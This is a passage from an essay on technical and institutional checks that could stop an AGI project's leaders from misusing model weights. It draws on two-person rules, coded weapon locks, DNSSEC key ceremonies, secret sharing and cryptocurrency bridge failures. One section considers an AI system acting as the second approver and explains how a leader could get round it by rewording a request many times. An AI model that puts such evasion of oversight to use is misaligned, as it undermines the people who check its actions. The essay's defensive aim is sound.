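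Schelling's distinction between accidents and decisions helps explain why these people mattered. In a 1960 article carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he argued that accidents do not cause wars but can trigger the decisions that do, so governments have to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. A fully automatic penalty leaves no decision to constrain, so a false alarm from a faulty sensor would destroy the model before anyone could check the alarm.

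### Destroying the model or suspending it

Suppose an outside board acts for the public and can erase or suspend a model. The model is worth 60 to the public, in arbitrary units. The chief executive commits a modest breach that gains the project 8 and costs the public 5. Erasing the model would sacrifice 60 to prevent a loss of 5, so the executive can ignore that threat.

Now suppose each week of suspension reduces the project's payoff by 3 and the public's by 1. The project would lose its entire gain from the breach before the end of the third week, but the board could hold out for five weeks before the suspension harmed the public more than the breach did. If both sides know these figures, the executive has a good reason to back down early, or not to commit the breach at all.

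False triggers widen the gap between the two penalties. The table assumes that each penalty is automatic and has a 1% chance of a false trigger each year, and that the board can restore a suspended model within a week.

| Cost to the public | Erasure | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Using the penalty after a real breach | 60 | 1 a week |
| One false trigger | 60 | 1 |
| Average cost of false triggers over ten years | 5.7 | 0.1 |

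Over ten years, the expected harm to the public from accidental erasure would exceed the harm from a breach. A board that had calculated this would not install the device, so an executive who had also calculated it would suspect the board was bluffing if it claimed to have installed one.

The threat of erasure is believable when the breach is bad enough. If the public would lose 500 from leadership capture, the board should be willing to lose 60 to stop it. But a leader can achieve capture in small steps, none of which loses the public anything like 60. Schelling saw the same weakness in threats of retaliation, because an aggressor who moves "in moderate bites" has less reason to fear them.

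Suspension also fits what Schelling wrote about making people stop something they are already doing. Carrying out such a threat often means punishing the other side until it complies. A suspended project can get its model back at any time by reversing the breach, which is impossible if the model no longer exists. Suspension does the kind of steady weekly damage that he compared to a small weekly risk of disaster, but without the disaster.

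Since the board can lift a suspension, the leader may wait for it to give in to the angry customers it will hear from every day. The board can strengthen its position by adopting a rule in advance that keeps the model suspended until inspectors confirm that the project has reversed the breach.

Suspension is weakest against a leader who wants to seize control rather than just make more money. In the earlier game, the prize for a seizure could grow to 50. At 3 a week, the leader would lose only 30 over ten weeks of suspension, so a leader who could break the lock in that time would still gain. The weights also still exist while the model is suspended, and the leader may have capable AI systems to help recover them. A project might therefore keep erasure as a last resort, allowing the automatic device only to suspend the model and requiring several people to agree before anyone destroys it.

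## Two-person rules and who they leave unbound

The two-person rule is an old safeguard that allows an action only if two authorised people both take part. Requiring several people to agree before anyone destroys a model is one use of it. In the American nuclear forces, each of the two must also know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong.

A two-person rule works only if the two people are independent, meaning that whatever leads one of them astray is unlikely to affect the other. If each of two engineers would go along with a theft of model weights one time in 100, and their decisions are independent, both will go along one time in 10,000. But if in one case in 200 something makes both of them agree, such as an order from a manager they share, that chance rises to about 51 in 10,000.

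A two-person rule is also weaker when the requester picks the second person. If any of 50 colleagues can approve a request and each has a 1% chance of approving a bad one, a thief who asks them all has a 39.5% chance of getting an approval, provided that nobody who refuses reports the request. A project can remove most of this added risk by assigning the approver at random and logging every refusal.

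### Launch crews and coded locks

The best-known two-person crews operate the American Minuteman missiles. Two officers sit on duty in an underground capsule. When a launch order arrives, they check it against codes from a safe that has two padlocks, and each officer knows the combination to only one. Both must then turn their keys at almost the same moment. In the original design the switches were about twelve feet apart, so one person could not reach both. The two officers' command counts as a single vote, and normally a second capsule must send the same command before any missile launches, so four officers have to act.

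If an attack has destroyed the other capsules, one crew's launch vote takes effect after a delay. The designers accepted a weaker safeguard in that case because they wanted to be able to launch the missiles after a surprise attack.

Two officers who spend long shifts underground together may not stay very independent. A permissive action link deals with this by taking part of the decision away from the people near the weapon. This coded lock prevents a warhead from arming until someone enters a code that higher command sends with the order. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress visited allied bases and found very few Americans guarding the bombs. Guards who conspired, or an ally that seized a base, would still lack the code.

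The armed forces had a serious objection to code locks on nuclear weapons. They wanted the weapons to work whenever the president ordered their use and never otherwise, but every extra lock that helps prevent use without an order also makes a weapon somewhat less likely to work when ordered. A code might not arrive if an attack had cut communications or killed the people who held it. For decades American missile submarines had no such locks, because a submarine might be out of contact when a war began.

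A disputed story about the Minuteman force illustrates this conflict. In the 1960s Defence Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a similar coded lock for the missiles' launch equipment. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s who later studied nuclear command, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros so that a missing code could never delay a launch. He recalled a checklist on which crews confirmed that the dials showed only zeros, and said the practice lasted until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

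Blair had worked with the equipment, which gives his account some weight, but the public record does not settle whether he was right. If he was, the commanders whom the lock was meant to restrain also chose its code, and the official who ordered the lock could not tell that it was useless. An AGI project's leaders could make a lock on the model weights useless in the same way if their own staff configured it.

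### The president acts alone

None of these safeguards restrains the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The president would normally consult advisers, then read out a code from a personal card to prove their identity to officers at the Pentagon. Those officers would turn the president's choice into a coded order for the crews. Nobody else has to agree to the order, including the defence secretary, the military chiefs and Congress.

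The US president can order a nuclear launch without a second signature partly because that signature might come too late. A missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, and one from a submarine sooner. Giving the decision to an elected civilian also keeps it away from generals. But the two-person rule and the coded locks therefore bind only the people below the president. The locks even increase the president's power relative to everyone else's, since they prevent a rebellious commander from launching but don't restrict the president.

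The rule also does not encourage subordinates to question where an order comes from. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

Officers still have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. General John Hyten, then in charge of the nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and would offer lawful alternatives. But a crew that receives a short coded message cannot judge whether an order is legal, and a president can replace a general who refuses. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war, but none has become law.

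Adding officials does not help much if they depend on the leader. The Soviet procedure probably brought the defence minister and the chief of the general staff into the decision, but both were the general secretary's subordinates.

### The internet's root key

The organisation that looks after the internet's root key has a rule that binds its own leadership, because the rule requires outsiders to take part. The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses of computers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that the original system offered little protection against forged answers, so engineers added a chain of digital signatures called DNSSEC. The chain starts from a single root key, which every server that checks the signatures must have and trust.

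Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of the non-profit internet coordinator ICANN, operates the root zone key under the older name IANA. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating the device that holds the key takes three of seven "crypto officers". These officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with Public Technical Identifiers, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the list of top-level domains. Seven other outsiders each hold part of what is needed to recover the backups. Recovery takes five of them, and each must prove once a year that they still have their part.

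Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony*, a hosting company's guide, describes how the officers use the signing key. Each officer has a smart card in a safe-deposit box inside a larger safe, and each box takes two keys to open. Three officers collect their cards, and a staff member then opens a second safe, which contains a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can sign with the key without revealing it. The same safe holds a laptop with no battery or hard disk, so no one can carry the key out on it. Staff lay the equipment on a table where everyone can see it, and the officers come up one at a time to insert their cards.

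Once the module is active, staff check that the signing request is the one Verisign sent, sign it and return the result. At least three officers must be present until staff switch the module off. According to *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020), everyone present checks each step and the public can watch a live stream. After a few hours, staff separate the pieces, seal them and put them back in the safes.

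IANA's public policy gives the PIN for every officer's card as 11223344, so the PIN, like a code of eight zeros, keeps nobody out. The protection comes from the locked boxes, the outsiders who hold keys to them and the public record of each ceremony. The PIN's weakness does little harm because it is well known and nobody relies on the PIN.

Each signature lasts at most 21 days, and staff may not normally issue signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, so the operator has to bring the officers back every few months. If it could not, the signatures would expire and servers that check them would start rejecting genuine answers.

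### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, a day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff found that they could not open one of the two safes. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told participants that the operator might move the ceremony to its replica site in Virginia. Instead it called a locksmith, who according to The Register (2020) spent two full working days drilling out a government-grade lock. The safe was open by 15 February, and Davies, in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020), set the ceremony for midnight UTC that night, a little over three days late. The delay did no harm because the operator had left enough time before the old signatures expired.

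The pandemic caused a harder problem two months later, because the officers could not travel. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four outside representatives sent in their safe-deposit keys for the 23 April ceremony, and ICANN and Public Technical Identifiers staff stood in for them. Because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony would be, staff generated nine months of signatures instead of three, with the approval of ICANN's board. IANA had amended its policy on 7 April to allow this.

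The organisation bound by the rule relaxed it, and for one ceremony its own staff held all the cards they needed. They did so openly and with the outsiders' help, and there is no sign that anyone misused the key. But an AGI project's leaders could also declare an emergency, and might write the emergency rules themselves.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the safe-deposit boxes if the officers cannot attend and the signatures are about to expire. Staff film the work and prepare signed statements about it. If they cannot reach the facilities either, they may create a temporary key elsewhere. ICANN's leaders could therefore gain access to the root key without any officer's consent if enough staff obeyed them. The officers would probably find the damaged boxes at the next ceremony, so the rule makes misuse hard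 to hide but does not prevent it.

That may be enough for the root key, since engineers around the world could stop trusting a key that its operator had abused. It would protect model weights much less well. If a chief executive used a model to gain a decisive strategic advantage, discovering the drilled boxes a few months later might not help anyone.

Replacing the root key is slower than breaking into a box. Servers that update automatically accept a new key only if the old key has signed it and they have seen it for at least 30 days. The operator published the current replacement in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. This was only the second such change since the system began, and the first, in 2018, did not go entirely smoothly. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, described the second in advance as smooth and predictable. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*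 (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's announcement four days after the change that it had gone to plan, but that ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. The operator plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The long wait protects users from an operator who suddenly announces a new key of its own. A charter could likewise require a notice period before a lock is changed, during which outsiders can object and the old rule still applies.

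### What AI developers say they do

The two-person rules that AI developers have described are closer to those of the launch crews, because the approvers work for the company. Intelligence agencies provide a model for such rules. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden copied a large number of secret files from the US National Security Agency. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the agency now requires two authorised people to sign off on decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks, and monitors its staff for unusual behaviour.

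OpenAI said in 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including model weights, required approval from more than one party. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third tier of safeguards, for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It listed more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights. These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders have little means of checking how often staff refuse a request or who can grant exceptions.

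Developers and policymakers often describe such protections using a scale from the research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, grouped attackers by their resources, and defined a security level for each group, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
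| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The attackers SL5 is meant to stop might have over 1,000 people, including hackers, recruiters of spies and specialists who tamper with hardware. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would put extreme restrictions only on the small groups working directly with frontier weights. Most staff do not need to read the weights, and RAND suggests giving them interfaces that resist copying. A two-person rule is then more practical because it covers only a few people and requests.

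RAND's scale measures protection against theft, copying and mimicry. RAND chose this focus because training a model is very expensive while running a stolen one is cheap. It cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and a running cost of less than one cent per word for a model. But a chief executive who used the company's own computers to run the model for private ends would not have stolen anything. RAND wrote its recommendations for AI organisations to apply to themselves, so a company could reach SL5 without restraining its leaders.

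Insiders are hard to guard against even when the aim is only to prevent theft. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that its third security tier would protect against most attackers, including criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The promise excluded insiders working for a foreign state and "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

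The exclusion has a practical defence, since it is hard to protect a system from people who need it for their work, and the company already has its own reasons to keep that group small and well vetted. But the excluded group includes a chief executive who can request access. The definition also left some doubt about whether employees of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models in their data centres counted as insiders.

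No leading developer has published a two-person rule that binds its chief executive as a charter would require. A rule for all staff may stop the executive from copying the weights personally, but the executive can still instruct or replace the approver. To bind the executive, the rule would have to require a second approver outside the company's chain of command and prevent management from changing the rule alone. The root key's operator meets the first condition in normal times, though it keeps the list of officers itself.

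### Whether an AI system could be the second person

If AI systems take over the work of staff, the obvious second approver may be another AI system, and the possibility of a human refusing would then be lost. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of several South Korean commanders who disobeyed orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. It suggests limiting how much autonomous military force one person can command, or requiring several people to authorise its use. It also notes that AI systems keep records that other systems can inspect, so they are in principle easier to audit than people.

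In principle, an AI system could perform the second person's narrow task of comparing each request to copy or run the model weights with the charter and withholding approval if the request broke the rules. It would not tire after years of routine approvals, and nobody could offer it a job or threaten its family. This might work well against an ordinary thief in the company, because the leaders also want to stop the theft and have no reason to tamper with the reviewer.

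Making an AI approver independent of the leaders is much harder. If the chief executive controls its training, its instructions or the computers it runs on, the executive can change what it approves. Extra copies would not help, since they would tend to make the same mistakes. A model from another developer would be better, though it might have similar weaknesses if it was trained on similar data.

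A leader can also put the same request to an AI reviewer many times in different words. If each wording has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly approved, a leader who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A human approver would probably grow suspicious well before that. The designers of permissive action links dealt with code guessing by locking the device after a few wrong codes, and a similar limit would work here. After a few failures, the reviewer could refuse all further requests until an outside body had investigated.

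An outside body would also need to control the AI reviewer's weights, instructions and updates, and ensure that the locked weights could not be used without its approval. That body would then be the real second party, and the AI reviewer would handle its daily work. The body would still need a way to correct wrong refusals. If the project made 10,000 legitimate requests a year and the reviewer wrongly refused one in 1,000, people would have to review those ten refusals, and a chief executive who wanted to break the charter would have an incentive to disguise a bad request as one of them.

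## Splitting one key among several holders

A two-person rule works only if the guard or device enforcing it does, and whoever controls the device may be able to make it accept one approval instead of two. Secret sharing removes this weakness by dividing a key into parts, called shares. A quorum of holders can recover the key, but any smaller group learns nothing about it, whatever equipment that group controls.

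*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about physical locks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's mathematical version gives each holder a single number, no longer than the secret. An AGI project would split the short key that encrypts its model weights, and could then store the encrypted weights as an ordinary file.

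### A worked example with five holders

Suppose a project wants any three of five people to be able to recover a secret number, 13. The arithmetic uses a modulus of 17, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 16, so 25 becomes 8. The modulus has to be a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

The person who sets up the scheme, known as the dealer, writes a formula that starts with the secret and adds two terms with random multipliers. If the multipliers are 10 and 2, the formula is f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x². Each holder receives its value at one point:

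| Holder | f(x) before reduction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 10 + 2 = 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 + 20 + 8 = 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 + 30 + 18 = 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 + 40 + 32 = 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 + 50 + 50 = 113 | 11 |

The dealer then destroys the formula. Three points determine a formula of this type, just as two points determine a straight line, so any three holders can together calculate its value at x = 0, which is the secret.

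If holders 1, 3 and 5 meet, they multiply each share by a weight that depends only on who is present, and add the results. The weights are 15/8, −5/4 and 3/8. With modulus 17, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. Dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 13. The weights become 4, 3 and 11, and the sum is (4 × 8) + (3 × 10) + (11 × 11) = 183. Subtracting 10 × 17 leaves 13.

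Suppose holder 5 stays away. Holders 1 and 3 can calculate 32 + 30 = 62, but they still have to add 11 times holder 5's share, which they do not know. If that share were 0, the secret would be 11. If it were 12, the secret would be 7. Each of the 17 possible shares gives a different secret, so the two holders cannot rule out any number from 0 to 16. Because the dealer chose the multipliers at random, all 17 numbers remain equally likely, and the two holders have learned nothing about the secret from their shares.

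Most cryptography relies on calculations that would take any computer too long to finish, and a sufficiently advanced AI might find a shortcut. In a Shamir scheme that requires three shares, two shares contain no information about the secret, so no amount of intelligence or computing power can extract it from them. Someone could still guess a secret between 0 and 16 one time in 17, but a real key has around 10^77 possible values.

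### Using the key without rebuilding it

Shamir suggested that a company could use his scheme to sign cheques. Each executive would carry a magnetic card with one share, and a machine would accept any three cards, rebuild the signing key, sign the cheque and destroy the key. The machine briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who had tampered with it could keep a copy and sign cheques without the other executives. In an AGI project, the leader's own staff would probably run the machine. The internet's root key has the same limitation, since its hardware module contains the whole key and the officers' cards only switch it on.

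Desmedt and Frankel (1990) objected in *Threshold cryptosystems* that whoever receives all the shares may keep the key. They considered this especially harmful when the key has a public half, because that half is hard to replace once outsiders use it. They proposed an early form of threshold cryptography, in which the holders use their shares separately and combine only the results.

This threshold scheme builds on ElGamal encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a public number, but only someone with the matching secret number can open it. The secret 13 and its five shares can show how the scheme works, with a second modulus of 103. The powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps under this modulus, so the shares can serve as exponents.

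1. The project publishes 8^13, which reduces to 30, as its public key.
2. A sender wants to lock the number 5, which might be the key to a file of model weights. The sender picks a random number, say 6, and sends two numbers: 8^6, which reduces to 9, and 5 × 30^6, which reduces to 53.
3. Holders 1, 3 and 5 each raise 9 to the power of their own share. They get 34, 76 and 66, and pass these on.
4. Whoever collects the results combines them with the weights from before, as 34^4 × 76^3 × 66^11. This reduces to 93, which is also the value of 30^6.
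5. Dividing 53 by 93 under the modulus gives 5, because 5 × 93 = 465 reduces to 53.

Nobody calculated the secret 13 at any stage. To find holder 1's share, an eavesdropper would have to work out which power of 9 gives 34. That takes seconds with numbers this small, but cryptographers believe ordinary computers cannot do it with the numbers real systems use. Unlike Shamir's scheme, this method therefore relies on a calculation being too hard for an eavesdropper, and a large quantum computer could do it.

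The person who collects the results still learns the number 5. If that number opens a file of weights, they can keep the weights for good, so threshold decryption protects only the files that the holders have not yet opened.

Threshold signing suits a charter better in this respect, because a signature approves only one message. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (2019), a report from the US standards agency, explains a simple version that uses RSA, a common signature method. An RSA signature is the message raised to the power of a secret number. A dealer can split that number into three parts that add up to it. Each holder raises the message to the power of one part, and multiplying the three results gives the ordinary signature. An AGI project's chips would check a release order against one public key, no matter how many holders took part.

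That version needs all three holders, so any one of them can block a signature by refusing. A holder can also spoil the signature by sending a wrong result. The chips would reject it, but nobody would know which holder was responsible unless the scheme also made holders prove they had used their shares correctly. NIST points out that a k of n scheme can keep the key secret when up to k − 1 holders are disloyal, and can keep working when at most n − k drop out.

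NIST followed that report with a roadmap in 2020 and a public call for designs in January 2026. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks teams for specifications, working code and measurements, which NIST will use to develop later recommendations. By November 2026, NIST had listed 60 preliminary proposals. Forty covered signing and only seven covered public-key encryption, which includes the kind of shared decryption that Desmedt and Frankel proposed. NIST had not yet set a deadline for full submissions, so a project that wanted to base its charter lock on an official American standard for threshold schemes would have to wait.

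Some of the call's requirements are weaker than a charter would need. Teams must prove that their schemes withstand disloyal holders who break the protocol, but need only give an argument, not a full proof, that they withstand an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while watching the protocol run. A chief executive trying to win over key holders would be that kind of attacker. Brandão and Peralta relaxed the requirement because such proofs are technically difficult, but said they strongly preferred schemes that had them. They also accept schemes that a disloyal holder can halt, as long as the key stays secret.

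### Creating the key without a dealer

The dealer in Shamir's scheme knows the whole secret. Desmedt and Frankel still relied on a trusted centre to choose the key, and remarked that the centre could "blow itself up" after handing out the shares. If the project's engineers act as the dealer, outsiders have to trust that nobody kept a copy, because destroying one visible copy does not prove that no others exist.

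The holders can avoid this by creating the key together. Each of the five picks a random number, splits it using Shamir's 3-of-5 scheme, and sends one share to each of the others. Each holder then adds the four shares they received to the one they kept. The total is a share of the sum of the five numbers, because adding formulas also adds their values at every point. If the numbers are 3, 9, 14, 6 and 15, they add up to 47, which reduces to 13, but no holder has seen more than one of them. Each holder also publishes 8 raised to the power of their own number. The product of these five results is 30, the same public key as before.

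The key is unpredictable as long as at least one holder chose a number honestly and kept it private. The holders must commit to their numbers before seeing anything derived from the others' numbers, or the last to choose could influence the key. NIST explains that the method is harder for RSA because the holders must also jointly create a large public number from two primes that none of them is allowed to know.

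A dishonest leader could still give all five holders devices that secretly send their numbers to the leader. Holders would need to get their equipment and software from different suppliers, or have independent experts inspect it, for the joint method to be more secure than trusting a dealer to be honest.

### Refreshing the shares

A thief who stole one share a year would have a quorum of three after three years. The holders can prevent this by replacing their shares regularly without changing the secret. In the example, they add a formula that equals 0 at x = 0, such as 2x + x². The combined formula is 13 + 12x + 3x², and the five shares change from 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11 to 11, 15, 8, 7 and 12.

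Combining old shares with new ones does not recover the key. A thief with the old shares of holders 1 and 3 and the new share of holder 5 would calculate 32 + 30 + (11 × 12) = 194, which reduces to 7, the wrong answer.

Suppose each share has a 1% chance of being stolen unnoticed every month. Without refreshing, each share has a 45% chance of being stolen within five years, and a thief has a 41% chance of getting the three shares needed to recover a 3-of-5 key. If the holders refresh every month, the thief has to steal three shares within the same month, and the five-year risk falls to about 0.06%. The holders have to delete their old shares, because any three who keep theirs can still recover the secret.

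Refreshing also matters when people leave. Shamir's scheme lets a dealer create extra shares for newcomers without changing the others, but a departing holder's share remains valid until that person destroys it. If two of the five leave with their shares and two successors receive new ones, any three of seven people can form a quorum. If the leader has a 10% chance of gaining control of each share, the leader's chance of getting a quorum rises from 0.86% to 2.6%.

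Holders can also transfer the secret to a new group. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) studies how to do this when the new group follows different rules about who may act together. According to NIST, holders can do it in suitable schemes without rebuilding the secret. A captured quorum could therefore replace the remaining holders with the leader's allies without changing the public key that outsiders see.

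Bribery is beyond the reach of refreshing, since a corrupt holder receives a new share along with everyone else.

### The chances of capture and lock-out

A key shared among several holders can fail in two ways. In a capture, the leader controls enough holders to form a quorum. In a lock-out, too few holders can or will act. Let p be the chance that any one holder is captured, and u the chance that any one holder is unavailable. If the holders are independent, the two risks are:

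P(capture) = sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

P(lock-out) = sum, from i = n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The second sum starts at n − k + 1 because that is the smallest number of absences that leaves fewer than k people.

If any three of five holders can use the key and each independently has a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that exactly three are captured is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. Four captured holders add 0.045% and five add 0.001%, so the chance that captured holders can use the key is 0.86%. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being absent, the risk of lock-out is also 0.86%, because three absences leave too few holders to use the key.

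| Quorum | Capture | Lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With five holders, raising the threshold makes it less likely that enough shares are stolen to reconstruct the key, but more likely that too many are lost to recover it. Adding holders can reduce both risks. If each share independently has a 10% chance of being stolen and a 10% chance of being lost, requiring five of nine shares brings each risk down to 0.09%. Shamir recommended having one fewer than twice as many holders as the threshold, as in this example, to protect against both.

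Adding holders does not always make a key safer, however, because each one is another person to corrupt or rob. NIST warns that a threshold scheme with a low threshold can be easier to attack than an ordinary key. If each holder independently has a 20% chance of being captured, the chance that at least two of five are captured is 26%, so a single holder would be safer than a 2 of 5 quorum.

The results also depend heavily on p, the chance that any one holder is captured, which nobody can measure in advance. A 3 of 5 quorum has a 0.12% risk of capture if p is 5%, and 16% if p is 30%. A leader who is trying to win holders over, and can try a fourth person when the third refuses, may well push p towards 30%.

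Which error is worse depends on what the key does. If the key releases new models, a lock-out causes only a delay, unless the holders have permanently lost their shares. But if the project needs the same quorum to suspend a dangerous model, a leader can protect that model by controlling enough holders to block the quorum. Under a 4 of 5 rule, two holders are enough. Shamir noted that a threshold scheme gives a large enough minority the power to block the rest.

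A charter could avoid this problem by using two keys, one requiring four of five holders to release a model and the other requiring only two of five to suspend one. If the leader had a 10% chance of capturing each holder, they would have about a 0.05% chance of being able to force a release, and the same chance of being able to block a suspension. The drawback would be more wrongful suspensions, since any two mistaken or hostile holders could order one.

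### When the holders are not independent

The formulas don't apply when the holders are not independent, as with two engineers who have the same manager. Suppose one person appoints three of the five holders, and those three will follow that person's instructions. Whoever controls the appointer then controls a quorum, so the quorum is at least as likely to be captured as the appointer is. If the appointer has a 10% chance of being captured, the total risk is about 10.8%, more than twelve times the 0.86% that the formula gives.

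Even that figure is too optimistic when the appointer is the chief executive whom the key is meant to restrain, because what matters is what happens after the chief executive decides to break the charter. Even if each of the three appointees obeys only 80% of the time, and each of the other two holders can be won over 10% of the time, the chief executive gets the three holders needed to use a 3 of 5 key 59% of the time.

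Holders can also have unequal numbers of shares. Shamir proposed giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that three executives could sign a cheque together or the president could sign alone. This is sensible for a company that trusts its president, but under an AGI project's charter it would give the leader the entire key. Because a threshold signature looks the same as an ordinary one, outsiders could not tell that only one person had signed.

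NIST describes an alternative called a multi-signature, in which each person signs with a separate key and anyone can check who signed. It can also require signatures from people in different roles, such as one from each of three groups. A charter could use this to require approval from, say, a staff representative, an outside director and a public official, so that no single appointer could fill a quorum.

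Desmedt and Frankel suggested identifying holders only by pseudonyms, because they worried that holders who knew one another might be unable to resist colluding. Anonymous holders would also be harder to bribe or threaten, but the public could not check whether they all worked for the leader. A charter could instead have a court or auditor verify the holders' identities and independence without publishing their names, though a leader might then focus on corrupting that court or auditor.

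Holders appointed by different parties may still share a weakness, such as a government that can arrest them all or the same faulty software. If an event has a 2% chance of compromising every holder at once, adding more holders cannot bring the risk below 2%. The best defence is to choose holders who live in different countries, work for different employers and use different equipment.

### Multichain and Ronin

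Two failures of cryptocurrency services show how a key that officially has many holders can have very few in practice. Both services were bridges, which hold customers' assets on one blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and issue equivalent tokens on another. Customers therefore have to trust whoever controls the bridge's keys.

Multichain said that it used multi-party computation, a group of methods, including threshold signing, that let several computers compute together without revealing their secrets to one another. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Singapore High Court, 2024), a customer claimed that the terms of use described the nodes, the computers that ran the bridge, as "incapable of one-person control".

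Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, on 21 May 2023. According to the team's statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the node operators then found that they had lost access. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could use. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* adds that the police had also taken his computers, phones and hardware wallets, which store cryptocurrency keys. Blockworks' *Multichain* quotes the team as saying that all its funds and server access were "with Zhaojun and the police".

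More than $127 million in assets left the Multichain bridge on 7 July 2023. The Fantom Foundation, a customer, argued that this was possible because Multichain's chief executive had ultimate control over the assets. The court awarded the foundation about $2.2 million, but Multichain did not take part in the case, and the judge said he was making no finding on the merits of the claims. The Multichain team's admission is narrower than the foundation's claim, since it concerns access to the servers, and someone might be able to shut down a server without being able to read the key shares on it.

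Splitting the key among nodes did not protect the bridge from the loss of one man. His detention locked out the legitimate operators and left him and the police with the only known access to the servers. In the formulas, a key whose shares are all in one person's account counts as having one holder, however many nodes there are, so the risks of capture and lock-out are 10% each.

The Ronin bridge, which served players of the online game *Axie Infinity*, needed signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that approved withdrawals. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. In March 2022, Sky Mavis disclosed that an attacker had obtained its four keys and a fifth belonging to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users, and had taken cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million. The DAO had given Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf in November 2021, during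 a period of heavy traffic. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission.

With nine independent validators, each with a 10% chance of capture, the risk of an attacker getting the five keys needed would have been 0.09%. If one company holds four of the keys, an attacker who captures it needs only one more, and the risk rises to 4.1%. If the company can also sign for a fifth validator, the risk is 10%, the same as for a single holder.

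Neither case involved a leader breaking a charter, and both companies were far smaller than an AGI project. But an AGI project would face the same pressure towards convenience that put Ronin's signatures in one place. Busy outside holders might let the project host their servers, store their backups or sign for them in an emergency, which would give the project more control without changing the official number of holders.

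An annual test like the one for the root key's backup holders would reveal lost shares, but it would not have revealed the problem at Multichain before the detention, because the operators could still log in. To check that nobody else can use a holder's share, inspectors would have to trace who owns each server, who can reset its passwords, who keeps the backups and who has permission to sign on the holder's behalf. They would also need to repeat the inspection whenever any of these changed, since Ronin's permission stayed in place for months after the reason for it had ended.

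## Shared control over model weights

Splitting a decryption key among independent holders protects model weights well in storage, but less well when the model is in use. To answer a question, a chip converts it into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, and an ordinary chip cannot do this without reading the weights. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, running a model requires full access to its weights.

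On an ordinary server, the people who run the machine could then copy the weights, and in an AGI project those people usually work for the leader whom the lock is meant to bind. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the same risk for users' data, where a provider that controls both the hardware and the software can bypass every security mechanism and read all of the data.

### Enclaves that wait for a quorum

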